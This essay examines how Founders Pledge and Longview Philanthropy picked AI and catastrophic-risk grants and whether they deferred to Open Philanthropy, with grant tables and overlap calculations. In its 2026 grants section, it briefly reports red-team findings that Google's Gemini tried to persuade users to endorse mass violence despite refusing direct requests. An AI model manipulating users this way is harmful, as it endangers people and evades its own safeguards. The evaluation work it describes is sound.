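Some time after the update, Founders Pledge put four of the five recommendations to a vote, leaving out the Center for Health Security. Erik Bergman, a member who co-founded the marketing company Catena Media, gave $100,000 and let the audience at Founders Forum, a technology conference in London, decide where it went. The founders and investors heard about the four options and each voted for one, according to Founders Pledge's *Safeguarding the Future of Humanity*.

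| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| CHAI | $43,280 |
| Tetlock's forecasting research | $22,390 |
| CSET | $17,910 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (biosecurity) | $16,420 |

The amounts are odd because the money was divided in proportion to votes. They are consistent with a total of 67 votes, divided 29, 15, 12 and 11, which would mean that 29 people chose the AI research laboratory and 12 chose the AI policy think tank. This is weak evidence that entrepreneurs prefer technical work to policy, because they voted after short presentations and one persuasive speaker could have changed the result.

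Bergman said he wanted to raise awareness as well as give, and he probably did. The game added little money to AI governance, since $17,910 is about 0.03% of CSET's founding grant. The audience also added little independent judgement, because they could choose only among organisations that Founders Pledge had already approved, and that approval drew on Open Philanthropy's research.

### The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

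For its largest AI-related grant of 2022, Founders Pledge instead gave $1.86 million to start the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which studies the dangers of new military technology.

Founders Pledge based its case for the lab on its own report on military uses of AI, and expected the lab to work on several of the measures the report favoured. One was studying AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Another was confidence-building measures, which are small steps, such as exchanging information, that rival states take to reassure each other. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* calls confidence-building measures a possible "AI governance mechanism", so the lab's work counts as AI governance, though with a military focus.

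Before recommending the grant, staff spoke with people from defence and national security and examined the scholars' earlier work. Andrew Reddie, who was to lead the lab, had criticised American policymakers for exaggerating the race to build hypersonic missiles. Founders Pledge took this as a sign that the lab would criticise government programmes when they deserved it, which it saw as an advantage over research centres that depend on government money. The faculty directors included Janet Napolitano, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, which was likely to give the lab access to officials. Ruhl joined the lab's advisory board to help ensure that it "stays true to its mission", which let Founders Pledge keep some influence over the lab.

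Founders Pledge did not cite Open Philanthropy's recommendation in this case. This is the strongest example from before 2023 of the advisers using their own judgement on AI governance, but it has weaknesses as evidence. Founders Pledge described itself as the seed funder, and a well-connected group at Berkeley might have found money elsewhere. The scholars had a record of success, but the lab itself did not. Founders Pledge also recommended nothing beyond the $1.86 million for the time being, although it thought the lab could use much more later.

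Founders Pledge continued to borrow recommendations in 2022. In its report for that year, it described expanding its relationships with research partners, including Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, "to source recommendations more rapidly". It also mentioned more specialised researchers in the same passage, which helps to explain the change. Before he arrived in late 2021, Ruhl had run a programme on technology and world order at a University of Pennsylvania think tank, so he could judge a security laboratory in ways that a generalist would have found hard.

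### The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

Ruhl also ran the fund that Founders Pledge opened on 26 October 2022. In his EA Forum post *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (christian.r, 2022), he described a special emphasis on relations between great powers, because a hostile rivalry makes several other disasters more likely. The fund covered war, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Within AI, its scope ranged from autonomous weapons to transformative AI.

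He pitched it to both longtermists and other donors. One idea was an agreement between states on incidents involving autonomous weapons. It might make an accidental war less likely now and later give people worried about more powerful systems something to build on. Donors who cared only about the present generation therefore also had a reason to fund it, which was less clear for a paper on the distant future.

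He presented the fund as a complement to existing funders. Founders Pledge was in touch with other longtermist grantmakers and expected to fund some projects jointly with them. Its listed targets included small funding gaps and grants that needed a quick decision. Ruhl later called the approach "hits-based" in *Election Candidate*, an appeal for votes in a donor contest. A hits-based funder accepts that many grants will fail in the hope that a few succeed spectacularly.

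The fund opened with ten weeks of 2022 left, so it barely overlaps with the period before 2023. It also stayed small for some time. According to the totals in Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, it paid out about $1.9 million from its launch to the end of 2024, hardly more than the Berkeley lab received in a single grant. Larger projects needed other money. Yang describes a $3 million grant that Founders Pledge made in 2023 to seed a biosecurity organisation. Members probably supplied most of that money directly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had brought the idea to Founders Pledge.

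### The 2024 guide to advanced AI

Founders Pledge returned to AI as a separate subject on 21 June 2024, when it published *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024). Tom Barnes, a Founders Pledge researcher, had spent part of that year on secondment to the British government as an AI policy expert, and came away convinced that governments were not ready. The full report is 140 pages long.

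The guide has four priorities, and Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* pairs each with an organisation, apparently in this order:

- global resilience: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- government capacity: the Institute for Law and AI
- coordination between the major players: the Effective Institutions Project
- technical safety research: FAR AI

In 2019, governance was in its early stages and was the last of three approaches in the report, which recommended no policy organisation. In 2024, three of the four priorities concerned institutions and one was technical. None of the five earlier recommendations reappeared. Barnes started with AI, divided the problem into parts and looked for an organisation to suit each one, whereas the 2019 report covered AI in one chapter of a survey of threats that might end civilisation. Founders Pledge said that it had recently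 evaluated all four organisations itself. Its announcement did not mention Open Philanthropy, though we can infer little from that about whom Barnes consulted.

One organisation in the guide, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had received a large grant through Founders Pledge in 2021, three years before the guide appeared. The published lists therefore do not reliably show when Founders Pledge began to favour an organisation.

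Barnes had described companies as racing ahead without enough caution because society would bear the harm. A reader commenting on the version that Founders Pledge posted to the forum replied that developers would die in an AI catastrophe like everyone else, so a fully informed company would have no reason to race towards one. The reader saw the real problem as ignorance, because nobody can predict what widespread AI will do over decades. If companies race because others would bear the harm, the answer looks like a tax or regulation, and donors should fund people who can get one passed. If the problem is ignorance, research into how AI will develop looks like a better use of their money. The reader's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can accept a small risk of disaster for a large private gain while everyone else shares only the risk. Barnes's four organisations seem defensible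 on either view, since a government with more capacity can both regulate AI and learn more about it.

### What the fund supported in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the fund took in $8.3 million, three times as much as in all its earlier years combined, but paid out only $1.7 million of this, to ten grantees. Seven of the grants, worth about $990,000 in total, dealt with AI in some form, and four of those paid for unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries. The largest, $250,000 to the Center for a New American Security, paid to bring together people from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The three Asian economies make much of the equipment and many of the chips that advanced AI needs, but they had no regular forum for discussing its risks. Another $100,000 went to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism on AI, partly to diversify the center's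 funders.

The next grants focused much more directly on AI systems. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five, worth about $1.16 million together, of which members gave $200,000 directly. FAR AI received $500,000. Its researchers had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused the same request made directly. After they told Google, the company cut the rate of this behaviour by more than 50 percentage points. The grant paid for similar tests for the European Union's AI Office, whose enforcement powers over advanced AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Apart Research received $200,000 for related tests, and the EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 to make results from different laboratories comparable.

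The other two grants went to organisations that work on politics. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI Security Institute, which Founders Pledge feared a less supportive government might dismantle. Future Matters in Berlin received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations, many of which had responded separately, and sometimes in contradictory ways, to the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Two of the five grantees, FAR AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, were on Barnes's 2024 list, so the guide was still influencing grants two years later.

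Founders Pledge now presents its distance from the largest funders as an advantage. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, it claims to fill gaps where their money is "too slow, too politically constrained, or too closely associated with specific actors". Talks between rival powers offer some support for this claim. Founders Pledge estimates that American involvement in such talks attracts only $1 million to $4 million a year from all donors, so a fund of its size can matter there. But it also works closely with Coefficient Giving on biosecurity, and in 2025 it set up a joint fund for nuclear risk with Longview and two other partners. Outside scrutiny of its choices is limited. According to its *Founders Pledge*, Giving What We Can used to recommend the fund because Founders Pledge ran it, and stopped when it decided to rely only on evaluators it had examined itself.

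## How Longview Philanthropy chose what to recommend

Founders Pledge put its recommendations on its website, where anyone could compare them with Open Philanthropy's. Longview sent most of its recommendations privately to a small number of rich clients. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, is one of the few clients whose names are public. The clearest public sign of Longview's interest in AI governance before 2023 came in August 2022, when it named GovAI as a likely grantee of a new fund, though the fund's first round did not include GovAI.

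### One full-time grantmaker

Patrick Brinich-Langlois described Longview while deciding whether to give it money. He had won a $500,000 donor lottery, in which donors pool their gifts and a random draw decides who directs the whole sum. In July 2021 he set out his options and asked for advice in an EA Forum post, *What would you do if you had half a million dollars?*

Longview then had one full-time employee, Kit Harris, whose main job was grantmaking. Four colleagues helped with grants, and Longview had just hired four part-time research assistants. Most of its clients gave $1 million or more a year, which is roughly its present threshold. Longview investigated a few grants in depth, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund quickly assessed many applications and published its evaluations. Longview shared its reasons only with its donors and other grantmakers. Brinich-Langlois thought this was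 reasonable because publishing is less important for an adviser with so few clients.

Longview was in regular contact with Open Philanthropy, and the exception for other grantmakers meant that staff there could learn what Longview thought of a policy institute when the public could not. Outsiders have little evidence about whether the two organisations reached their opinions separately.

The missing part of the record is also much larger than the visible part. The first grants from Longview's public fund, announced in December 2022, totaled $175,000. A single client giving $1 million a year would have given more than five times that amount in 2022 alone.

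Some of the early work became public. By 2021 Longview's website mentioned support for Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk. Longview also reviewed the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, Marc Lipsitch's group at Harvard, several times before 2023. In December 2021, according to the EA Forum, it started a programme on nuclear weapons and brought in Carl Robichaud, who had led nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York for more than a decade. Open Philanthropy contributed $500,000 to his work in April 2022, according to its page *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*. Longview therefore had a specialist in nuclear policy while generalists were probably still handling AI.

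Obvious candidates for a client who wanted to fund AI governance in those years included GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, which Founders Pledge's members supported in 2021, and the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group that later became the Institute for Law and AI. None of them was in the public fund's first round, but Longview's clients could have given to any of them without announcing it. How much they gave, if anything, is unknown.

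Longview may also have worked on AI policy itself before 2023. Open Philanthropy gave it €720,000 for a project with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to develop policies that might reduce existential risk from AI. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy — AI Policy Development at the OECD* reproduces the grant description without a date, so the project may have begun in 2023 or later.

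### Did Longview prefer established organisations?

One reader who replied to Brinich-Langlois thought the Long-Term Future Fund was a better choice than Longview. Longview was trying to attract philanthropists who might not consider themselves effective altruists, and an odd grant could put them off. The reader expected Longview to choose things that made sense to an outsider, such as "an established organisation like MIRI or CHAI" (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation). The reader thought Longview would be less likely to pay for a clever person to spend more time on research, even if that did more good.

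The reader was mostly guessing. They had found nothing at first glance on Longview's website about its new general-purpose fund, and they called the contrast with the Long-Term Future Fund a "suspected difference". Their best evidence was the support for Slovic, a distinguished academic who could probably have found the money elsewhere. Both of their examples were technical research institutes, so the comment is weak evidence of how Longview treated policy work.

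Someone else replied that Longview's past grants were only a partial guide, because staff had been recommending projects to particular clients. In the new fund, donors would contribute money and staff would decide how to spend it. This person thought the change would help somewhat, but that staff might be extra conservative at first to show that they would respect donors' preferences.

The head of EA Funds, which hosted the Long-Term Future Fund, also expected clients' preferences to limit Longview, but saw this as a possible reason to give it unrestricted money. Longview might find promising projects that its donors would not fund, and referring them to EA Funds or Open Philanthropy might not always be easy. With unrestricted money, Longview could fund them itself. A year later, Townsend was more optimistic, telling readers that Longview could refer such projects to other funders.

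Longview describes itself quite differently. It says that its grantmaking principles are to be risk-neutral and to follow the hits-based model that Ruhl used at Founders Pledge, and that matching even one of the great philanthropic successes of the twentieth century would justify the effort. The staff could have held these principles even if the reader was right about the grants, since the clients made the final decision. Longview's early public grants aren't enough to show whether the reader was right, because Longview chose them partly for being easy to explain.

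### The Longtermism Fund

Longview and Giving What We Can launched the Longtermism Fund on 11 August 2022. Longview chose the grants, and Giving What We Can wrote about them for donors. Townsend and colleagues gave four examples of organisations that the fund would probably support if it were paying out that day:

- the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, for work on pandemics
- the Council on Strategic Risks, for work on nuclear weapons
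- CHAI, for technical research on AI
- GovAI, for research on AI policy

Longview evidently thought well of GovAI by then, though the list does not show who had investigated it. The fund did not accept applications, so Longview's staff or the experts they consulted would have had to find new policy groups themselves.

According to Giving What We Can, Longview's staff spent thousands of hours a year looking for good projects for all their donors, then picked out those that suited the fund. The fund did not run separate investigations for its first round. Its grants are therefore a small sample of the projects Longview liked, biased towards work that newcomers could follow. Confidential or strange projects were much less likely to appear.

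Donors had given just over $175,000 when Longview chose the first grants in December 2022, and it allocated nearly all of it:

| Grantee | Amount | What Longview expected the money to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $70,000 | Graduate students, affiliated researchers and research infrastructure |
| SecureBio | $60,000 | Scientists, a trial of air sanitisation and a new policy unit |
| Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team | $30,000 | Researchers studying how to improve the long-term future |
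| Council on Strategic Risks | $15,000 | Nuclear policy, advocacy and fellowships |

Of the four examples from August, only CHAI and the Council on Strategic Risks received grants. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation led by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, received the pandemic money instead of Johns Hopkins. No organisation devoted to AI governance received anything. CHAI talked to policymakers, but Longview's grant to it was for research.

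Longview gave no public explanation for leaving out GovAI. The fund had decided to spread its money across several causes, to show donors how it might divide larger sums later, and its $175,000 perhaps left room for only one AI grant. GovAI may also have had little need for a few tens of thousands of dollars, since larger funders had already given it so much. But the fund was meant for organisations that wanted many donors, and GovAI, a policy institute that got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, fit that description well.

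Longview chose CHAI because of its record in training researchers and building the academic field. Founders Pledge had already recommended CHAI, partly because Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy had praised it for similar reasons. Longview may have reached its opinion independently, since anyone who studied CHAI would probably have noticed how many researchers it trained.

The Longtermism Fund intended to pay these grants in January 2023. Giving What We Can later admitted that it should not have given a date, because checks on the grantees and the grant agreements were still unfinished. The fund therefore paid no grants before 2023, and it is relevant to the earlier period as evidence of Longview's judgement.

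### Who judged the AI grants

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who often wrote about effective altruist funders, questioned the fund's expertise in AI in a comment on the day of the launch. He asked why these managers were chosen, since none seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity, and he had the impression that AI grants could be "gnarly to evaluate".

Michael Townsend replied the next morning that the whole Longview team would contribute, and that the managers listed on the page were especially likely to. In areas outside their focus, such as AI and biosecurity, he added, the grants would be "heavily informed by others with expertise", including the work of Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund.

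This is the most direct public statement from before 2023 about how Longview would judge AI grants. Townsend did not work for Longview, and he said under the same post that Longview was mainly responsible for grantmaking, so he may have put it more strongly or more loosely than Longview would have. But Longview's chief executive and Kit Harris co-wrote the announcement with him, and neither corrected him in that discussion.

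The announcement supports his account. Townsend and colleagues wrote that the fund might "in the medium or long-run" become able to do its own grantmaking and find opportunities that nobody else would have funded, so they did not expect it to do much of that at the start. Before the launch, Townsend had also asked Open Philanthropy's staff about the idea, and they responded positively. When Sempere asked whether the best projects would be easy enough for donors to understand, Townsend looked through the grants that Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund had already made and concluded that there was plenty of suitable work. This was a sensible way to estimate how much such work existed, but it could not identify projects that both funders had missed.

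Townsend had named two funders as sources of expertise, but FTX collapsed before Longview chose the first grants, so only Open Philanthropy remained.

How much Longview deferred depends on how it used the information. Giving What We Can now says that Longview's staff know some of the fund's grantees well, for instance because they helped to start them, and that for other grants they form their own judgement of another funder's evaluation. Reviewing an evaluation critically is better than copying its conclusion but worse than investigating afresh. The adviser may notice that the budget is too large or that the argument for the project is weak, but will not hear from people who had left the organisation if the first funder never spoke to them.

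We don't know whether Longview's private clients received the same kind of advice. They were giving far more, so Longview may have commissioned outside experts or spent longer on each grant. But it had the same staff, and Harris and a few colleagues could not have known AI policy, biosecurity and the other fields it covered equally well.

### The fund after 2022

The next round, in August 2023, was more than three times as large, and most of the money went to AI. The largest grant, $220,000, went to ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. Its staff tested whether new AI models could do dangerous things, and had examined GPT-4 and Claude before their release in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. Longview counted this work as AI governance because it was the first step in a possible way of regulating AI. Each large new system would be tested for catastrophic abilities, and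 any system that had them would require strong guarantees that it would not use them.

ARC Evals was new and needed millions of dollars more over the following 18 months. Someone reading about Longview in 2021 would have pictured an adviser that favoured established institutes, and supporting ARC Evals does not fit that picture. However, ARC Evals had partnerships with two leading AI companies, so it was a less surprising choice than an unknown researcher would have been.

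The other AI grant, $110,000, went to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard for research on how AI models work internally. Longview chose them because other experts had given their earlier work excellent reviews. It was still relying on outside opinion, as Townsend had predicted, though this time apparently from specialists in the subject. Giving What We Can did not say who at Longview had evaluated either grant.

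In November 2023 the fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can told donors that the new name did not mean a material change in its grantmaking. Longview took over the grant reports, which left Giving What We Can freer to assess its former partner, and it went on to recommend the fund. The AI grants by then looked very different from those of the first round, as Longview's list of grants on the EA Forum shows:

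| Year | Grantee | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CHAI | $70,000 | Technical research |
| 2023 | ARC Evals, later Model Evaluation and Threat Research | $220,000 | Testing AI models for dangerous abilities |
| 2023 | Harvard University | $110,000 | Research on how AI models work internally |
| 2023 | FAR.AI | $100,000 | Finding weaknesses in highly capable AI |
| 2024 | Six European civil society organisations | $733,000 | Helping to draft rules under the EU's AI Act |
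| 2024 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advice on AI and biosecurity policy |

Governance grants rose from nothing in the first round to about 30% of the fund's money in 2023 and about 80% in 2024, counting the last two grants in full. GovAI and the Legal Priorities Project do not appear among the fund's grants for these years.

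The European grants are the best example of the fund doing what it was well suited to do. The six organisations had been invited to help draft the AI Act's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations for general-purpose AI models. They needed money quickly, and other participants would have been less likely to trust them if all their money had come from one interest group. Longview could pay them out of many small gifts. One adviser still chose all six, so only the source of the money was independent.

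The change may have come from better knowledge of AI inside Longview, or from new opportunities for funding. After the release of ChatGPT, governments started to write rules for advanced AI, and there was far more policy work to pay for. A generalist could have seen that the drafting of a European law was a good opportunity.

### The AI programme and its private fund

By 2025 Longview did have AI specialists. Aidan O'Gara had worked at GovAI, the research group Epoch and the Center for AI Safety, and Zach Freitas-Groff had a doctorate in economics from Stanford. Sempere's complaint would hardly have applied to O'Gara, but as a former GovAI employee, O'Gara came from the same small circle of organisations that Longview had been choosing from.

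Longview announced that year, in *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors*, that it would help people who wanted to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and already understood the case for it. Earlier clients gave at least ten times as much and had usually needed teaching as well as recommendations. The new donors would have an introductory call and receive recommendations suited to their interests, nationality or industry. They could also pay into a private pool called the Frontier AI Fund.

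Longview argued that a gift through this service could be worth several times as much as one from an existing donor. It had in mind projects the largest donors were unlikely to fund fully, projects that could accept money only from certain kinds of donor, and organisations that needed a wider range of funders. A European policy group that could not take American money would be an example of the second kind. Longview was promoting its own service, so its estimate deserves some caution, but the reasoning is sound for anyone giving to a field with one dominant funder.

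Selecting projects in this way makes Longview less likely to repeat Open Philanthropy's choices, but no less dependent on contact with Open Philanthropy. An adviser has to know the largest donor's plans to know which projects that donor will leave short of money. In 2022 Longview used the contact mainly to find out which AI projects were good, and by 2025 it also needed the contact to find out which good projects were still short of money.

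The Frontier AI Fund opened in the last quarter of 2024 and had raised $8.6 million by the time of the announcement, according to Longview's post on the EA Forum. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* records that the fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, for work ranging from engineering to advocacy about regulation. Longview shows the full report of these grants only to people considering giving more than $100,000. *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) explains that private reports allow Longview to support ambitious, risky or confidential projects.

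In the same post, from November 2025, Longview said that it had directed over $50 million that year to more than 50 projects, including some on nuclear weapons. The public fund had taken in about $1.5 million, equal to roughly 3% of that amount. The fund made six grants in 2025, including support for talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and arms control, and for bringing skilled people into government. Longview's AI staff had also supported advocacy on American AI policy and research into hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that could help governments verify how owners use the chips. The AI team grew from two grantmakers to six by the end of 2025.

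Longview is now closing its public fund. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* lists 30 September 2026 as the last date for gifts to arrive and reports more than $3.5 million in grants since August 2022. Longview said that running such a fund well took sustained attention, and that it was better at advising major donors. It suggested that small donors give to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund instead, though it had not evaluated that fund in depth. The Risks and Resilience Fund had also given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview plans to publish one more report on the fund's grants, and after that most of its AI recommendations will go only to its major donors.

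## How far the recommendations overlapped with Open Philanthropy's grants

By the end of 2022, Longview and Founders Pledge had publicly backed 12 organisations or researchers working on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or catastrophic risk in general. Open Philanthropy had funded at least seven of them first. Only three of the 12 worked mainly on AI governance, so any claim about how closely the advisers followed Open Philanthropy in that field rests on very few cases.

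### The 12 recommendations

An organisation appears in the table if an adviser recommended it, chose it for a grant from a public fund or named it as a likely grantee before 2023. Longview's private recommendations are missing, and so are gifts that Founders Pledge's members chose for themselves, which could be large. Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks* reports that members gave $30.3 million to charities working on global risks in 2023, but only $9.2 million of that went to opportunities that Founders Pledge recommended.

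| Organisation or researcher | Field | Adviser and date | Open Philanthropy's earlier support | Open Philanthropy first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Technical AI safety | Founders Pledge, 2019; Longview, 2022 | From 2016; $5.6 million by early 2019, over $17.1 million by June 2022 | Yes |
| Center for Health Security | Biosecurity | Founders Pledge, probably 2019; Longview, 2022 | Staff had suggested it to individual donors | Yes |
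| CSET | AI governance | Founders Pledge, probably 2020 | From January 2019; $55 million | Yes |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (biosecurity) | Biosecurity | Founders Pledge, probably late 2020 | Already recommended it | Yes |
| Philip Tetlock | Other (forecasting) | Founders Pledge, 2020 | From March 2016; at least $500,000 | Yes |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Other (several risks) | Founders Pledge, 2021 | Had already funded it | Yes |
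| Paul Slovic | Other (psychology of risk) | Longview, by 2021 | None known | No |
| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | AI governance (military) | Founders Pledge, 2022 | None; the lab was new | No |
| GovAI | AI governance | Longview, August 2022 | From May 2020; nearly $3 million | Yes |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Nuclear | Longview, 2022 | None known | No |
| SecureBio | Biosecurity | Longview, December 2022 | From November 2021, to its leader's research group at MIT | In part |
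| Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team | Other (several risks) | Longview, December 2022 | By July 2021, to Rethink Priorities for other work | In part |

Open Philanthropy's grants to the AI organisations were far larger than anything the advisers are known to have sent them. It launched CHAI with $5,555,550 over five years and renewed its support in January 2021 with $11,955,246, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. It also gave a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $403,890 in July 2017, partly to hire contractors and part-time staff to assist CHAI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. Another $705,000 followed in November 2019, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*.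 By June 2022, Open Philanthropy had given about 95% of CHAI's total from the three funders counted in the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.

CSET received even more. After the founding grant, Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38,920,000. This brought the total to $101.9 million in under three years, roughly 34 times what GovAI had received by mid-2022. Most of GovAI's money came from a two-year, $2,537,600 grant that Open Philanthropy made in December 2021.

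By number, the overlap is at least seven out of 12 (58%), or nine (75%) if the partial cases of SecureBio and Rethink Priorities are included. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Support for Kevin Esvelt's Research* shows that Open Philanthropy had supported the MIT research group of Esvelt, who leads SecureBio, with a grant in November 2021 and $100,000 in March 2022, but the group and SecureBio are separate. Open Philanthropy had also paid Rethink Priorities for research on AI governance, but Longview's grant was for a different Rethink Priorities team. Slovic and the Council on Strategic Risks may have had Open Philanthropy money that is not widely known. The Berkeley lab is the only one of the 12 that certainly had none, so the true figure is between seven and 11.

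Open Philanthropy had already funded six of the seven organizations that Founders Pledge recommended. Longview also recommended seven, but the only clear cases of Open Philanthropy funding them first were CHAI, the Center for Health Security and GovAI. Longview's public fund never made a grant to the Center for Health Security or GovAI, so if only its grants counted as recommendations, only CHAI would remain.

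Counting the overlap by money supports no conclusion, because a single large gift can change the result. Three sums are public: $1.86 million for the Berkeley lab, the $175,000 that Giving What We Can (2022) announced for the Longtermism Fund's first grantees, and $100,000 from the giving game at Founders Forum, which probably took place in 2021 or 2022. Of this $2.1 million, $170,000 (8%) went to organisations that Open Philanthropy had clearly backed before. Including the two partial cases raises the share to 12%. Without the lab, which accounts for most of the total, the overlap is 62%, or 95% with the partial cases. One undisclosed gift of $2 million to CHAI would raise the 8% to just over half, and rich clients do make gifts of that size.

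The AI governance organisations in the table are CSET, GovAI and the Berkeley lab. Open Philanthropy had funded two of them before the advisers named them, so the advisers could have copied its AI governance grants only in those two cases. CSET is the only one of the three on Founders Pledge's list of standing recommendations. Longview named GovAI as a likely grantee but did not then fund it, and the Berkeley lab works mainly on military technology.

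### Why a high overlap proves little

Suppose a field has 20 organisations and Open Philanthropy funds 18 of them. An adviser who has never heard of Open Philanthropy and picks five at random has about a 55% chance of picking only its grantees, because 8,568 of the 15,504 possible choices contain no one else.

An adviser who copied Open Philanthropy would match its grants every time, so a perfect match is less than twice as likely from a copier as from an adviser choosing at random. If you had thought copying and random choice equally likely, a perfect match should raise your confidence that the adviser copied only from 50% to about 64%.

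The same match would mean far more in a field where Open Philanthropy funded only 12 of the 20 organisations. An adviser choosing five at random would then pick only its grantees in 792 of the 15,504 possible cases, or about 5%. The significance of a match therefore depends on how much of the field the large funder already covers, and nobody has a full list of the organisations that could have used a donation for AI governance in 2020. If Open Philanthropy funded nine in ten across all the advisers' fields, 12 random picks would include about 11 of its grantees, which is the top of the advisers' actual range. The total alone gives no reason to suspect copying.

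### Three explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation for the overlap is that few organisations could take money for AI governance work. Open Philanthropy had funded most of them, so any adviser would have recommended some of the same ones.

Another possible explanation for the overlap is deference, since neither adviser had an AI specialist when it made its first AI recommendations and both were in touch with an organisation that had one.

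The advisers may also have honestly reached the same answers as Open Philanthropy because they began with the same beliefs about what matters and the same willingness to fund risky projects. All three organisations cared about the very long run and described their giving as "hits-based", a phrase Open Philanthropy used for its AI governance grants in 2020.

These explanations overlap, and more than one can be true of the same grant. But they predict somewhat different things.

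| Explanation | Timing | Organisations outside effective altruism | After the advisers hire specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Either funder may come first, especially at new organisations | There are few to pass over | Little changes until the field grows |
| Deference | Open Philanthropy nearly always comes first | Advisers pass over those that Open Philanthropy has not recommended | Choices move away from Open Philanthropy's |
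| Shared outlook | Funders arrive at about the same time, in either order | All of them pass over work unrelated to extreme risks | Little changes if the specialists think alike |

### Who came first

Open Philanthropy was earlier in every case where it made a grant. Founders Pledge recommended CHAI more than two years after Open Philanthropy's first grant. With Tetlock the gap was more than four years, since Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* dates that grant to March 2016. Longview named GovAI more than two years after Open Philanthropy began supporting it. On the face of it, this looks like deference to Open Philanthropy, because two funders who shared an outlook and were each searching the field would probably have arrived closer together, and the smaller one would sometimes have been first.

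The comparison is unfair to the advisers, though. Longview did not exist in 2016, and Founders Pledge did not publish its report on existential risk until 2019. No other funder could have supported CSET before Open Philanthropy, which helped to create it. A fairer comparison would use organisations that started or became independent once both advisers were at work: the Stanford initiative in 2020, GovAI when it left Oxford in June 2021, SecureBio, and the Berkeley lab in 2022.

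Open Philanthropy was in some way ahead at the first three of those. Its connection with GovAI went back furthest, since its 2020 list includes grants for Allan Dafoe, later GovAI's director, at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018. But GovAI had been an independent organisation for about six months when Open Philanthropy made its large grant in December 2021, so an adviser had time to bring in a donor. If Longview or Founders Pledge did so, it has stayed private. Founders Pledge was ahead only at Berkeley. One in four is a poor result for an adviser looking for opportunities that Open Philanthropy had missed, but four cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

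The advisers' own explanations are better evidence of deference to Open Philanthropy than the dates are. Founders Pledge credited Open Philanthropy's research when it published its five recommendations, and Townsend said much the same about AI grants at the launch of the Longtermism Fund. Founders Pledge's recommendation of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative is an example. The initiative, based at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, ran a summer research programme, conferences and courses on threats to humanity. Founders Pledge's write-up, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, again calls Open Philanthropy a research partner that recommends the organisation. It also cites the initiative's funding from Open Philanthropy and its work with scholars at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as reasons for confidence, calling the two "organizations whose judgment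 we trust".

Open Philanthropy was the first to judge whether the initiative deserved money, but Founders Pledge worked out how its members could help. It identified two things donors could fund at about $100,000 a year each: a postdoctoral fellow and part of the salary of the co-director Paul Edwards, who had no tenured post. It also looked at the records of Edwards and his co-director, and warned that the benefits of teaching undergraduates would be slow and hard to measure.

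Founders Pledge's reliance on others' opinions had a further weakness in the case of CHAI. It said that it deferred to Daniel Dewey on technical AI safety, and Dewey was also Open Philanthropy's investigator for at least two of the grants that supported CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. He was therefore unusually well informed about CHAI, but his own grants would look better if it succeeded. Because Founders Pledge relied on Dewey, it could not check his opinion as a second adviser with no stake in those grants could have.

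### The organisations they passed over

A shortage of organisations to fund is a weaker explanation for the overlap than it first seems. In 2020, Open Philanthropy counted 22 of its grants as almost entirely AI governance. Leaving aside scholarships and a grant to an individual, these went to about 14 institutions, including the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the RAND Corporation, the World Economic Forum and MIT. Most were large, respectable institutions with no connection to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy said it did not mind whether a grantee was interested in transformative AI, as long as the work was likely to help.

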